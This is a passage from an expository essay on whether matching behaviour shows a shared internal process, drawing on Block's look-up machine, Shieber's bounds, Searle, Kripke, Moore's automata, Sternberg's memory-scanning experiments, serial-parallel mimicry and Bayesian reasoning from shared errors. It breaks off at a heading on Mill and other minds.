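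Block thought the machine was unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. One of his stories makes it natural to think that the machine fails because its replies are second-hand. In the story, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, Black against the first and White against the second, and repeats each one's moves against the other. He seems to play brilliantly until we learn his method. But Block added in a footnote that a machine with the same contents would be just as unintelligent if it had come about through a cosmic accident and nobody had thought of the replies. Unlike Block, Adler would have looked at how the machine came by its ability.

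The Encyclopedia questions Block's verdict. The machine does process information, though inefficiently, and someone might credit it with some intelligence based on that and its behaviour. But it does not work the way Aunt Bertha does. As Block noted, the evidence from cognitive psychology is overwhelmingly against the idea that people search a store of recorded conversations. The example therefore shows that matching behaviour can come from a radically different process, whether or not Block's verdict is right.

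### From dispositions to capacities

Behaviourists had faced counterexamples before. They had often described mental states as *dispositions*, roughly lists of conditionals of the form "given this input, the system produces that output". A paralysed philosopher has no disposition to answer questions, and neither does a clever person who has decided to play the fool. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no tendency to show it.

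These cases show that someone can have the mental state without the behaviour. Block noticed that they do not refute the claim that anything that behaves with perfect intelligence must be intelligent. An actor can feign pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could feign it well enough to answer every possible question.

A behaviourist can deal with the paralysed philosopher and the pretended fool by talking about *capacities* instead. A system has a capacity if it would produce a certain output when given a certain input while in a certain internal state. The philosopher would answer sensibly if her muscles worked, and the pretended fool would if he wanted to. On the behaviourist's behalf, Block therefore defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define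 "sensibly" without relying on the concept of intelligence.

But the look-up machine has this capacity too. It stores a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator might have typed, and will find it as long as the machine is working. Any definition that mentions only a system's possible outputs for given inputs will therefore include the machine. A behaviourist who wants to exclude it has to add a condition about how a system gets from the remark to the reply, and then whether the behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing.

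One might object that the machine does not cover every input, because it runs out after an hour, just as the printed list of sums runs out at 1,000. People with unlimited memory and patience could perhaps go on talking for ever. Block accepted that there may be such a difference. But a behaviourist cannot state it without discussing what happens inside a person, because it depends on distinguishing her language mechanisms from her memory and motivation. Real people also have limits. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and programmers could in principle give a machine enough replies to last that long.

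### How big is the table?

Suppose the keyboard has 30 symbols: the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. An interrogator who types 300 characters, which is fifty or sixty words, chooses among 30 symbols 300 times. The number of possible strings is

30^300 ≈ 10^443,

because 30 is about 10^1.477, and 1.477 × 300 is about 443. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could store one entry, the machine would need about 10^363 universes. The strings already outnumber the atoms at the 55th character.

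Most of these strings are gibberish, but the programmers can't simply leave them out, because an interrogator is free to type gibberish, and a machine that answers all of it with one general rule is no longer just looking things up. Even without the gibberish, the table would be too large. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that, given the text so far, the next character is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. This leaves around 2^300, or 10^90, likely strings of 300 characters, still billions for every atom in the observable universe.

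For an hour-long test, Block started from George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense, which Block called an utterly arbitrary assumption, and the test uses a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible strings. The Encyclopedia reports McDermott's calculation that a table for fifty conversational exchanges would have about 10^22278 nodes. These estimates count different things, but nobody could build a table of either size.

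Block suggested restricting the test to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. But even then, there are more possible 28-word sequences than atoms in the observable universe.

### What a pass would tell us

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who defended Turing's test, raised the problem of size in 1978 when he responded to an early version of Block's paper. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Dennett proposed adding this to the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything without such an explosion.

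A machine of realistic size that can hold vastly more conversations than it could store has to *compress*. It must compose its replies from a much smaller stock of information, using methods that work across many conversations. Similarly, the one-line formula n(n+1)/2 can replace a list of any length giving the sums of the whole numbers from 1 to n, because someone who has the formula can calculate each sum when needed.

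Shieber (2015, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*) called the worry about memorised answers the best argument against such tests. In his 2007 paper, he tried to show that passing one would rule out memorised answers for all practical purposes. To do this, he first has to infer from the test-taker's answers how it would have answered other questions.

If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a partly red board land on red, the red area is very unlikely to cover less than half the board. The same reasoning applies to a machine that can handle at most half of all possible lines of questioning. If we test it on k lines chosen at random, the probability that it handles more than three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16), by Shieber's calculation. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

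A machine needs little memory to store answers to the questions an interrogator actually asks, but the memory it needs to store answers to even half of the questions the interrogator might have asked grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber compared this requirement with a deliberately generous estimate of how much the universe could store. He supposed that one bit could fit into every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the scale at which physicists currently expect the structure of space to break down. This gives about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. A table of answers that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, since 2^670 is roughly 10^200. At one bit per character, this is about 670 characters or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words, or four minutes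 of talk.

The machine also has to fetch its replies, and because information cannot travel faster than light, it can only use storage close enough to reach in time. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounted for this and found that even at the same extreme density, a machine could keep going for only about 27 seconds. The storage within reach grows with the cube of the time available, while the table doubles in size with every bit of conversation, about 17 times a second at normal speaking speed. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

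If a machine passes a long, open test, we can practically rule out that it is a pure look-up table. A pass is far more probable if the machine composes its replies than if it has stored them all, so it is strong evidence that the machine composes them, though not a logical proof.

However, the strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Shieber's calculation assumes that the interrogator picks questions at random from all possible ones, but people ask about the weather, childhood and favourite foods, and programmers can prepare for that. In a contest at the Boston Computer Museum in 1991, five of ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a person. Block, one of the referees, reports that the program's topic was "whimsical conversation" and that most of the judges did not know how to ask a tricky question. But when one judge accused the program of trying to make things difficult and added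 "aren't you?", its rules for swapping pronouns produced a garbled answer.

Reading a transcript also gives weaker evidence than asking the questions oneself. Shieber pointed out that an observer cannot tell whether the interrogator kept to topics the machine's makers had prepared. An interrogator who chose unexpected questions knows that she went beyond those topics.

Compression also does not show which process a machine uses. The running total and the formula both replace the printed list of sums, so a pupil who can answer for any n might be using either. ELIZA compresses too, since a version with two hundred lines of code can respond to any sentence, though often badly. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block's argument, and allowed that another argument might still show that passing is not enough for intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that other ways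 of merely simulating intelligence may be physically possible even if look-up tables are not.

### Block's answer

Block thought the size of the table didn't matter, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such an account. He compared their view to the claim that no bachelor is married. If "intelligent" just meant "able to pass the test", no unintelligent machine could pass, even in a universe with completely different laws of physics.

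He also thought that anyone who adopted Dennett's amendment had accepted psychologism, the view he was defending, because a definition that requires a system to avoid an exponential explosion places a condition on its internal processing.

Block did not think the amendment worked either. If it requires a system only to put off the explosion long enough to get through the test, he suggested, a smaller machine with a limited number of conversation trees and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's might qualify. People misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could do the same. If the amendment requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our methods may also work only for problems of a manageable length.

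This is a good objection to Dennett's definition, but it does little to defend the pure look-up table. A machine that relies on a few trees and many tricks has replaced most of its memory with procedures. We would then want to test how good those procedures are by asking harder questions.

Block suggested that the full machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes could perhaps fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replied that, under current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. Block's argument about the concept of intelligence does not depend on this suggestion. Block later wrote that the machine is logically but not physically possible.

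Block and Shieber therefore agree that behaviour does not guarantee the process, since Shieber concedes that a machine without the right process could conceivably pass. But someone who has questioned a real machine at length need not take the look-up table seriously as an explanation of how it works.

Block also imagined two computers that do not need an enormous look-up table. One calculates the path of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. The other uses a complete description of your psychological mechanisms to work out what you would say. Block argued that manipulating descriptions of your thinking is not obviously thinking. This is much more controversial than his verdict on the look-up table, because the second computer works through a description of each step of your thinking. In 2002 he told Shieber that the claim went too far.

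### Searle's Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. Searle follows rules in English that tell him which characters to write in response, and passes his replies back. His answers are indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, but he does not understand a word of them. He concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

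Block and Searle make different arguments, though people often treat them as one because both describe something that converses perfectly without understanding. Block objects to the particular way his look-up machine processes information, while Searle argues that running a program is never enough for understanding. If we replaced Aunt Bertha's tree of replies with a program that goes through the same steps as her own mind, Block's objection would no longer apply. He wrote that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent, even if little people inside do the manipulating. Searle's objection would still apply, because however sophisticated his rules were, he would be following them without knowing what the characters mean.

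The main reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored information, and that the system as a whole may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if he memorised all the rules and did the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still would not understand Chinese. His critics respond that a second process of understanding could be running in his head without his being aware of it.

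The argument relies heavily on our intuition about the man in the room, and such intuitions are easy to shift. William Lycan, replying to a similar example of Block's, imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's brain. Someone that small, watching the molecules bounce around, would find it absurd that they amounted to an experience, although in a person they do. Block agreed that this changes how we react to such cases, and warned against relying on an intuition without asking where it comes from. In his own example, it comes from the fact that the machine only looks things up. Searle's example includes no comparable fact about the program, because it is supposed to work for any program.

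If Searle is right, two systems can run the same program, and in that sense share a process, yet differ in whether they understand anything. That would limit what we can conclude from a shared process, but it would not make it harder to find out whether the process is shared, because the man in Searle's Chinese room does carry out the steps in his rules.

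## Which processes can inputs, outputs and timings never tell apart?

Long questioning can practically rule out a look-up table, because the table would have to be impossibly large. Many rival processes need no more space than the real one, so size can't rule them out. Excluding them all requires the real process to be *identifiable*, meaning that the available observations could in principle single it out from the other candidates. Whether it is identifiable depends on what the observer can record and which candidates remain.

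### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), invented a function called "quus". It gives the same answer as plus if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Suppose a woman has done thousands of additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Every answer she has given fits quus as well as plus. Then someone asks her for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if she has been adding all along and 5 if she has been "quadding".

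She will say 125, which rules out this version of quus. But a version that differs from plus starting at 1,000 fits all her answers so far, and there will always be another that differs only beyond the largest number she has tried. So no finite list of sums can settle which function she is computing.

Kripke was mainly interested in meaning. His imaginary sceptic asks what makes it true that the woman meant plus in the past, and claims that no fact about her does. One reply is that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in. She is also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who often forgets to carry can still mean addition by "plus".

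The problem is easier if we only want to know what a pocket calculator will do next. An engineer can open it and look for a step that compares the inputs with 57. She can then work out whether to expect 125 or 5, but not which outputs the makers would count as errors.

### Moore's machines

In a 1956 paper in *Automata Studies*, the mathematician Edward Moore proved a more general result about machines that can be studied only through their inputs and outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and each state has a visible output. Moore proved that after any finite experiment on such a machine, even one that uses several copies, there are other machines that would have given the same record. Some further experiment would tell them apart from the original.

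A lamp with one button is off at first, then alternates between on and off over ten presses. A machine with two states would do this, but so would one with eleven states that alternates for ten presses and then stays off permanently. An eleventh press would distinguish these two machines, but it would not rule out a machine with a few more states that stops alternating later.

Telling machines apart is much easier if they are known to have at most n states each. If two such machines ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs. We can show this by grouping all the states of both machines by output, then repeatedly splitting any group in which the same input sends two members to different groups. Every round that changes anything adds at least one group, and there cannot be more groups than states, so the splitting stops after fewer than 2n rounds. Each round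 corresponds to one more input. For machines with two buttons and at most ten states, trying every sequence of 19 presses is therefore enough. There are 2^19, or 524,288, of these, and the experimenter has to restart the machine before each one.

She will then know what the machine would do in response to any sequence of presses, however long, but she still won't know how it works inside. A lamp could cycle through four states (off, on, off, on), and no amount of pressing would distinguish it from the lamp with two. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* explains that Moore calls two states indistinguishable if every experiment gives the same outcome whichever of them the machine starts in. The two "off" states are indistinguishable, even if a gear inside the lamp is in a different position in each. So a bound on the number of states can solve Kripke's problem for a machine's behaviour without determining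 the process that produces it.

Moore also found that experiments can destroy the information they are meant to reveal. There are machines in which some experiment will distinguish any two states, but no experiment on a single copy is sure to show which state the machine started in. Four states are enough:

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
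| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off at the start, so the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing button 0 sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, and nothing afterwards can show which of them the machine started in. Pressing button 1 erases the difference between 1 and 2 in the same way. With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press a different button on each and work out which state that was. Psychologists often have only one copy, since a person who has solved a puzzle cannot see it for the first time again.

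### Sternberg's memory search

Two processes that always give the same answers may still take different amounts of time. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, used this to study how people search their memories. He showed undergraduates a series of one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they received a warning signal and then saw a test digit. They pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not, as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The eight students whose results he reported pulled the wrong lever on 1.3 per cent of the test trials.

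Their average response time increased in almost a straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit in memory. The line started at about 397 milliseconds, so they took roughly 435 milliseconds with one digit to remember and 625 with six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials, and the increase was nearly the same, at 38.3 milliseconds per digit.

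Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, or *serially*, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. The other 397 milliseconds of the response time would include seeing the test digit, pulling the lever and anything else that does not depend on how many digits are remembered. At this rate people would scan about 26 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can silently say the names of digits. Sternberg therefore thought the silent rehearsal his students reported was probably a separate process that kept the digits in memory.

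He also inferred that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that it continues to the end of the series even after finding a match. If people stopped at a match, they would make an average of 3.5 comparisons to find a digit in a series of six, but would need all six to tell that a digit was missing. The line for "yes" answers would then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers, a difference of about 19 milliseconds per digit. In the second experiment the slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. In the first they differed by 9.6, but mainly because "yes" answers were unusually fast when there was only one digit to remember. For two to six digits the difference was 3.1 milliseconds, which could also easily be chance.

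Sternberg suggested that scanning the whole list, even after reaching the matching digit, might be efficient if the scan has to stop whenever the brain checks for a match. Suppose each comparison takes 38 milliseconds and each check takes 100. Six comparisons and one check at the end take 328 milliseconds. Checking after each comparison takes 138 milliseconds per digit, or 483 on average to find a digit among six.

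### Parallel searches that look serial

People might instead compare the test digit with all the remembered digits at once, or *in parallel*. Sternberg excluded two versions of this idea. In the first, all the comparisons start and finish together, so extra digits would take no extra time. In the second, the comparisons start together but vary in length independently, and the person responds when the slowest one ends. This version is harder to exclude because response times would still increase with the number of digits. The more comparisons there are, the longer the slowest one is likely to take.

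They increase by less and less, however. Suppose each comparison is *exponential*, which means that its chance of ending in the next instant is the same however long it has been running. If one comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, the slowest of n takes

38 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

milliseconds on average. This is 57 for two digits and only 93 for six, against 228 for a serial search. Sternberg calculated the largest increase that any parallel search of this kind could produce, without assuming that the comparisons were exponential, and his students' response times increased faster than that.

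This argument assumes that a comparison takes the same time whether it runs alone or alongside others. But people doing several things at once often do each of them more slowly. Suppose that the brain can complete about 26 comparisons a second in total, and divides this capacity equally among the unfinished ones. With six digits, each comparison starts at a sixth of the full rate, and when one ends, the others share its capacity. On average, a comparison ends every 38 milliseconds, so all six take 228 milliseconds. Each extra digit therefore adds an average of 38 milliseconds, which produces exactly Sternberg's straight line even though the brain is working on all the digits at once.

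The mathematical psychologist James Townsend was one of several people who noticed such possibilities within a few years of the experiment. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) concluded that a straight rising line primarily shows that capacity is limited, which could be due to a serial search or a parallel search that slows down under load. A flat line is more informative, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up in exact proportion to the number of items, which is hard to believe of a brain.

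By 1990 many psychologists had gone back to treating a rising line as the sign of serial processing, and some defended this as the simplest explanation. Townsend replied that people's response times become almost flat with enough practice at some searches, and that it may be simpler to suppose a parallel search has gained capacity than that a serial search has become parallel. He also distrusted the compromise of calling a process serial by convention, because people soon mistake such conventions for facts.

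### The case of two items

One process can mimic much more than another's average times. Suppose a parallel machine processes two items at once, each in its own channel. The channels' finishing times are exponentially distributed, with rates a and b. A channel with a rate of 2 per second takes half a second on average. The machine responds when both channels have finished.

Both channels are running, so the first completion occurs at rate a + b. The probability that item 1 is the one completed is a/(a+b). The other channel's remaining time then has the same distribution as if it had just started, because an exponential process is equally likely to end in the next moment however long it has been running.

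We can now describe a serial machine that does the same. It begins with the first item with probability a/(a+b), and otherwise with the second. Whichever it begins with, it works on that item at rate a + b. Then it works on the item left over at that item's own rate, which is b for the second item and a for the first. With a = 2 and b = 1 per second, both machines behave as follows:

| Order of finishing | Probability | Average time to first finish | Average further time | Average total |
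|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item, then second | 2/3 | 1/3 s | 1 s | 4/3 s |
| Second item, then first | 1/3 | 1/3 s | 1/2 s | 5/6 s |

The overall average is 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 5/6 = 7/6 seconds. We can check this directly for the parallel machine, where the slower of two exponential channels takes 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a+b) seconds on average, or 1/2 + 1 − 1/3 = 7/6. The two machines also have the same probability of each item finishing first and the same full distribution of finishing times, so someone who timed both items on a million trials could not tell which machine was which.

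But some serial machines have no parallel equivalent of this kind. A serial machine might take half a second on item A when it starts with A, and a full second on item B when it starts with B. The parallel machine cannot reproduce this, because the time of its first finish doesn't depend on which item finishes first. Townsend pointed out that serial models are in some respects more general for response times. For accuracy, parallel models are often more general, because stopping a parallel process early can leave any number of items partly done.

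Townsend also warned that a parallel machine does not work like a serial one just because, for some experiment, its mathematical description is contained in that of serial machines. A tenth of a second into a trial, the parallel machine is probably working on both items and the serial machine on only one, a difference in process that the data do not show.

### Pictures or descriptions?

The same difficulty arose in the 1970s in a dispute about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid figure from different angles. The time people took again rose in a straight line, this time with the difference between the angles. One explanation was that people turned something like a picture in their heads. Other psychologists thought the brain stores descriptions, such as a list of which parts join which.

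The American psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not decide between these theories. Suppose that every picture corresponds to exactly one description, and call the translation from pictures to descriptions f. Whenever the picture theory applies a process P to a picture, the description theory can use the process

P* = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹

which, read from right to left, means: translate the description into a picture, apply P, and translate the result back. If the picture theory applies several processes in a row, the translations in the middle cancel out. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus.

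Marr's numerals are a simple example. One machine stores 37 and doubles it to 74. Another stores XXXVII, converts it to 37 to double it, and stores the answer as LXXIV. If both print their answers in Arabic numerals, nobody can tell from the output which machine uses Roman numerals inside. The conversions take time, but the second machine might have faster parts, so timings might not distinguish them either.

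A description theory can explain Shepard and Metzler's result even without translation. The description might list the positions of a figure's corners, and the process might rotate them one degree at a time. Larger turns would then take longer, just as they would for a picture. Anderson concluded that without decisive evidence from physiology, nobody could establish whether mental images are pictorial. He thought psychologists could still prefer one theory on other grounds, such as simplicity or efficiency.

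In one of two replies published in 1979, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth objected to the way Anderson constructed the rival theory. Its process contains the original process, with a translation before and after it, so it is hardly an independent account of how people think. The translations also need time and memory, and a proof that they exist does not show that a real system could perform them quickly enough.

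The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that Anderson had set the standard for a theory too low. A theorist who can adjust the process freely can easily match one set of results. For example, a process can rotate a list of corner positions one degree at a time or by any angle in a single step. A theorist who chooses one-degree steps because response times rise steadily with the angle would have chosen the single step if the times had been the same for every angle. Pylyshyn wanted theorists to specify a system's basic operations first, and then use the same operations to explain many tasks.

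Anderson's proof shows that an experiment tests a representation and a process together. Response times that increase with the angle are evidence for pictures only if we also assume that pictures must turn gradually. But the proof lets a rival theorist choose any process that compensates for a different representation. Pylyshyn and Hayes-Roth were right that a theorist who has to explain many tasks with the same limited mechanisms does not have that freedom.

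### Strong equivalence

Pylyshyn developed his standard further in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He called two systems *strongly equivalent* if they compute the same function by the same procedure, at a stated level of description. He set this level at the *functional architecture*, the basic operations available to a system. We explain the rest of the system's thinking in terms of these operations, and use biology or engineering to explain the operations themselves.

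One test of strong equivalence is whether the same problems are relatively hard for both systems. A computer may be a million times faster than a person, but if they use the same procedure, the problems that take the person longer should also take the computer more steps. This test would distinguish a pupil who keeps a running total from one who uses a formula, but it would not distinguish the serial machine from the parallel one when there are two items.

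Intermediate results provide another test. People can think aloud as they solve a problem, and their remarks may show whether they go through the same stages as a program. Thinking aloud works better for a chess problem than for a comparison that takes 38 milliseconds.

Pylyshyn's most distinctive test was whether people's beliefs and goals affect an operation. If they do, he argued, the operation cannot be part of the fixed architecture. In one experiment, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map of an island and imagine a speck moving from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were further apart, which Kosslyn saw as evidence that mental images have spatial properties, as pictures do. When Pylyshyn instead asked people for the compass direction from one landmark to another, they did not take longer over greater distances. He concluded that Kosslyn's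 participants had used their knowledge that a moving speck needs more time to go further.

This result weakens the claim that images force people to cross the distance in between. It doesn't rule out picture-like images, since people might answer the compass question without scanning an image.

### Slowing one item at a time

Experimenters can also change one part of a process and measure how the total time changes. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders compared a task with a version that left out one mental step, and took the difference in time as the duration of that step. In 1969 Sternberg proposed keeping every step but slowing some of them. Townsend and others extended this method to parallel processes.

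Suppose that we can slow the processing of either of two items without affecting the other. An item takes an average of half a second normally and one second when slowed. The average total times, if the durations are exponential, are:

| Process | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, finishing both | 1 s | 3/2 s | 2 s |
| Parallel, waiting for both | 3/4 s | 7/6 s | 3/2 s |
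| Parallel, stopping at the first to finish | 1/4 s | 1/3 s | 1/2 s |

In the serial process, slowing one item adds half a second whether the other item is fast or slow. In a parallel process that waits for both items, it adds 5/12 of a second if the other item is fast but only 4/12 if it is slow, because some of the delay passes while the process is still waiting for the other item. In a parallel process that stops when the first item finishes, it adds 1/12 of a second if the other item is fast and 2/12 if it is slow. The directions of these differences do not depend on the particular numbers.

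The number of items is always two, so it no longer matters whether capacity falls as items are added. The method also exposes the serial mimic from the previous example. When the first item slows from a rate of 2 to 1, the mimic has to reduce the rate of its first stage from 3 to 2 to match the parallel machine, even if it begins with the second item and has not yet started the first. A machine that handled one item at a time, at a speed that depended only on that item, would not slow down in that case.

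The method depends on *selective influence*, the assumption that slowing one item leaves the processing of the other unchanged. If a blurred digit distracted people from the digit beside it, the method could give the wrong answer.

Townsend and Georgie Nozawa refined the method in 1995 by using the full spread of times instead of averages. At each moment, they compared the proportion of trials still without a response across four conditions: neither item slowed, only the first, only the second, and both. They then calculated how much slowing one item changed this proportion, and subtracted the change when the other item was fast from the change when it was slow. Plotted over time, the result is a curve that is first negative and then positive, with equal areas on each side of zero, for a serial process that finishes both items, and negative throughout for a parallel process that waits for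 both. These shapes do not depend on the durations being exponential.

Five people in Belgrade later did a version of Sternberg's task that made this test possible. They remembered two invented words, and the experimenters slowed a comparison by making a remembered word sound similar to the test word. The analysis used only trials on which the test word was absent, so people had to reject both remembered words. One person's curves looked serial whether the delay before the test word was 0.7 or 2 seconds, and another's looked parallel at both delays. The other three looked serial after the short delay and parallel after the long one, though one of these three fitted the serial pattern rather poorly. Averaging the response times of all five would have suggested a serial process.

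At a delay of two seconds, which Sternberg had also used, four of these five people seemed to compare the items in parallel. This does not refute his account of his own experiment, because they had only two items to remember, and the items were words instead of digits. Sternberg has continued to defend serial scanning, and has argued that some critics overlooked changes in procedure that produce different patterns of times. But the results from Belgrade make it risky to assume that people search their memories by a single process.

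Townsend described several other tests. In one, every item on a display is a target, and the person responds on finding any of them. A serial search takes as long with four targets as with one, because it needs to process only one of them. A parallel search processes all the items at once and ends when the fastest comparison finishes, so more targets usually mean a faster response. Experiments of this kind have mostly supported parallel processing.

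Another test limits how long people can look. If five items appear together for 200 milliseconds, a serial process can spend only about 40 milliseconds on each, while a parallel process gives each item the full 200. Showing the items one after another for 200 milliseconds each should make people much more accurate if they work serially, but not if they work in parallel. The experiments that Townsend cited again supported parallel processing. He recommended combining several methods, because each relies on its own assumptions and a few models can still predict the same results. The answer may also differ between tasks. In one group of pattern-matching experiments, people seemed to handle simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially.

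### Limits on resources and changes to the parts

A candidate process also has to run on the available equipment. Limits on memory exclude the large look-up table, and limits on speed exclude other processes. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises something in half a second can have used only about a hundred successive steps. This excludes any program that needs thousands of successive steps, and it would exclude many of Anderson's compensating processes if their translations were long. A serial search through six digits is short enough to fit within the limit.

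If we can reach a machine's parts, we can learn more by changing them than by timing the whole machine. If we cut the wire to one channel of the parallel machine while it is working on two items, the other channel continues at its usual rate. A serial machine with a single processor has only one wire, so cutting it stops work on both items. The machine that stores Roman numerals would fail to double XXXVII if we removed its converter, whereas the machine that stores 37 has no converter. Even the two lamps that no sequence of presses can tell apart would behave differently if we removed one of the gear positions that only the four-state lamp has.

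This is much harder to do in a brain. In 1999 Kosslyn and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people who were comparing patterns of stripes. The pulses slowed them down whether they were seeing the patterns or imagining them. This is good evidence that the visual cortex contributes to such imagery, which timings alone could not have established. Pylyshyn still denied that such findings show that the brain uses pictures, because an area used in both seeing and imagining might represent things in some other form. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the representation itself, for instance by moving one stripe in the imagined pattern, and predict how the person's answer should change.

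## When does a match make a shared process more likely?

Experimenters can rarely change just one step in a person's thinking, so they usually have to argue from matching results. Even when a match does not prove a shared process, it can make one more likely. How much more likely depends on how often different processes would produce the same match.

### Odds before and after

Let S be the hypothesis that two systems share a process at some stated grain, D the hypothesis that their processes differ at that grain, and M the match. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

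P(S | M) / P(D | M) = P(S) / P(D) × P(M | S) / P(M | D)

where P(M | S) means the probability of M if S is true. On the left are the *posterior odds*, the odds on a shared process once we have seen the match. They equal the *prior odds*, which we would have given before seeing it, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*.

Here are two cases with invented figures. In one, both systems answer a set of easy questions correctly. In the other, both make the same pattern of odd errors.

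| Match | Probability if they share a process | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shared process, starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on easy items | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Same odd errors | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

The correct answers barely change the odds that the systems share a process, because systems with different processes would nearly always give them too. The unusual errors raise those odds much more because they are sixty times more likely if the systems share a process than if they don't, even though they are less likely than the correct answers in both cases.

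Errors that don't match are evidence against a shared process, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence a match gives for one. With the same figures, the ratio is 0.40/0.99, which lowers an even chance of a shared process to about 0.29.

After a match on one set of easy questions, matches on further sets add almost no evidence of a shared process, because a different method that works on the first set will probably work on the rest. If each set instead gave a system with a different process an independent chance to fail, matches on twenty sets would raise the probability of a shared process from 0.5 to about 0.75.

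### Why shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes

Two pupils who both say that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 may have used different methods, since every sound method gives that answer. Suppose instead that both write 5,000. A pupil who forms fifty pairs and wrongly believes that each adds up to 100 will get this answer. A pupil who adds the numbers one at a time would get it only if their mistakes happened to lower the total by exactly 50.

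A shared error is strong evidence of a shared process only if different processes would rarely produce it. Suppose two pupils add the numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them one at a time but stops at 99, and the other misremembers the formula as n(n−1)/2. Both get 4,950. These two mistakes give the same wrong answer for every n, so more sums of this kind wouldn't show which mistake a pupil had made.

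Editors of ancient texts have relied on this reasoning since the nineteenth century. Before printing, scribes copied each book by hand from an earlier copy. If two manuscripts share an unusual mistake, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from an earlier copy that contained it. Agreement where the text is correct tells an editor little about how the manuscripts are related, because both may preserve what the author wrote. Editors can therefore group manuscripts into families by their shared errors. They can also put some of them in order, since a manuscript that has all of another's errors and several of its own is probably the later of the two.

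A manuscript of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's *Discourses* in the Bodleian Library in Oxford has a stain that makes several words illegible. The other surviving manuscripts have gaps at the same place. Scholars concluded that all of them descend from the Oxford copy and were written after the stain appeared.

Editors give less weight to mistakes that scribes often make independently. When a word occurs twice in a few lines, a scribe's eye can jump from the first occurrence to the second and miss everything between them. Two scribes who had never seen each other's work might both do this at the same place. Manuscripts can also be related even if they don't share an error, because a careful scribe may have corrected it.

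Shared errors in manuscripts, however, are evidence that the manuscripts have a common source, not that the scribes worked in the same way. One scribe may have copied by eye while another wrote from dictation. One of the two pupils who wrote 5,000 may also have copied from the other. Before anyone treats a shared error as evidence of a shared process, including when they compare humans and neural networks, they have to rule out that one system copied the other's answer.

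### Where do the prior odds come from?

If a shared process had only a 1 per cent chance to begin with, it is still less likely than not even after a match on the odd errors in the table. But *Critical Notice*, a review of the American philosopher Elliott Sober's book on evidence and evolution, points out that in many cases any choice of prior probability would be arbitrary. Some philosophers therefore compare only the likelihoods. This shows which hypothesis a match favours, but not whether we should believe that hypothesis.

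Even a rough prior that two systems share a process can be based on good reasons. It should be higher if the systems inherited their processes from a common source, or if there are few ways to succeed at the task.

### Mill and the problem of other minds

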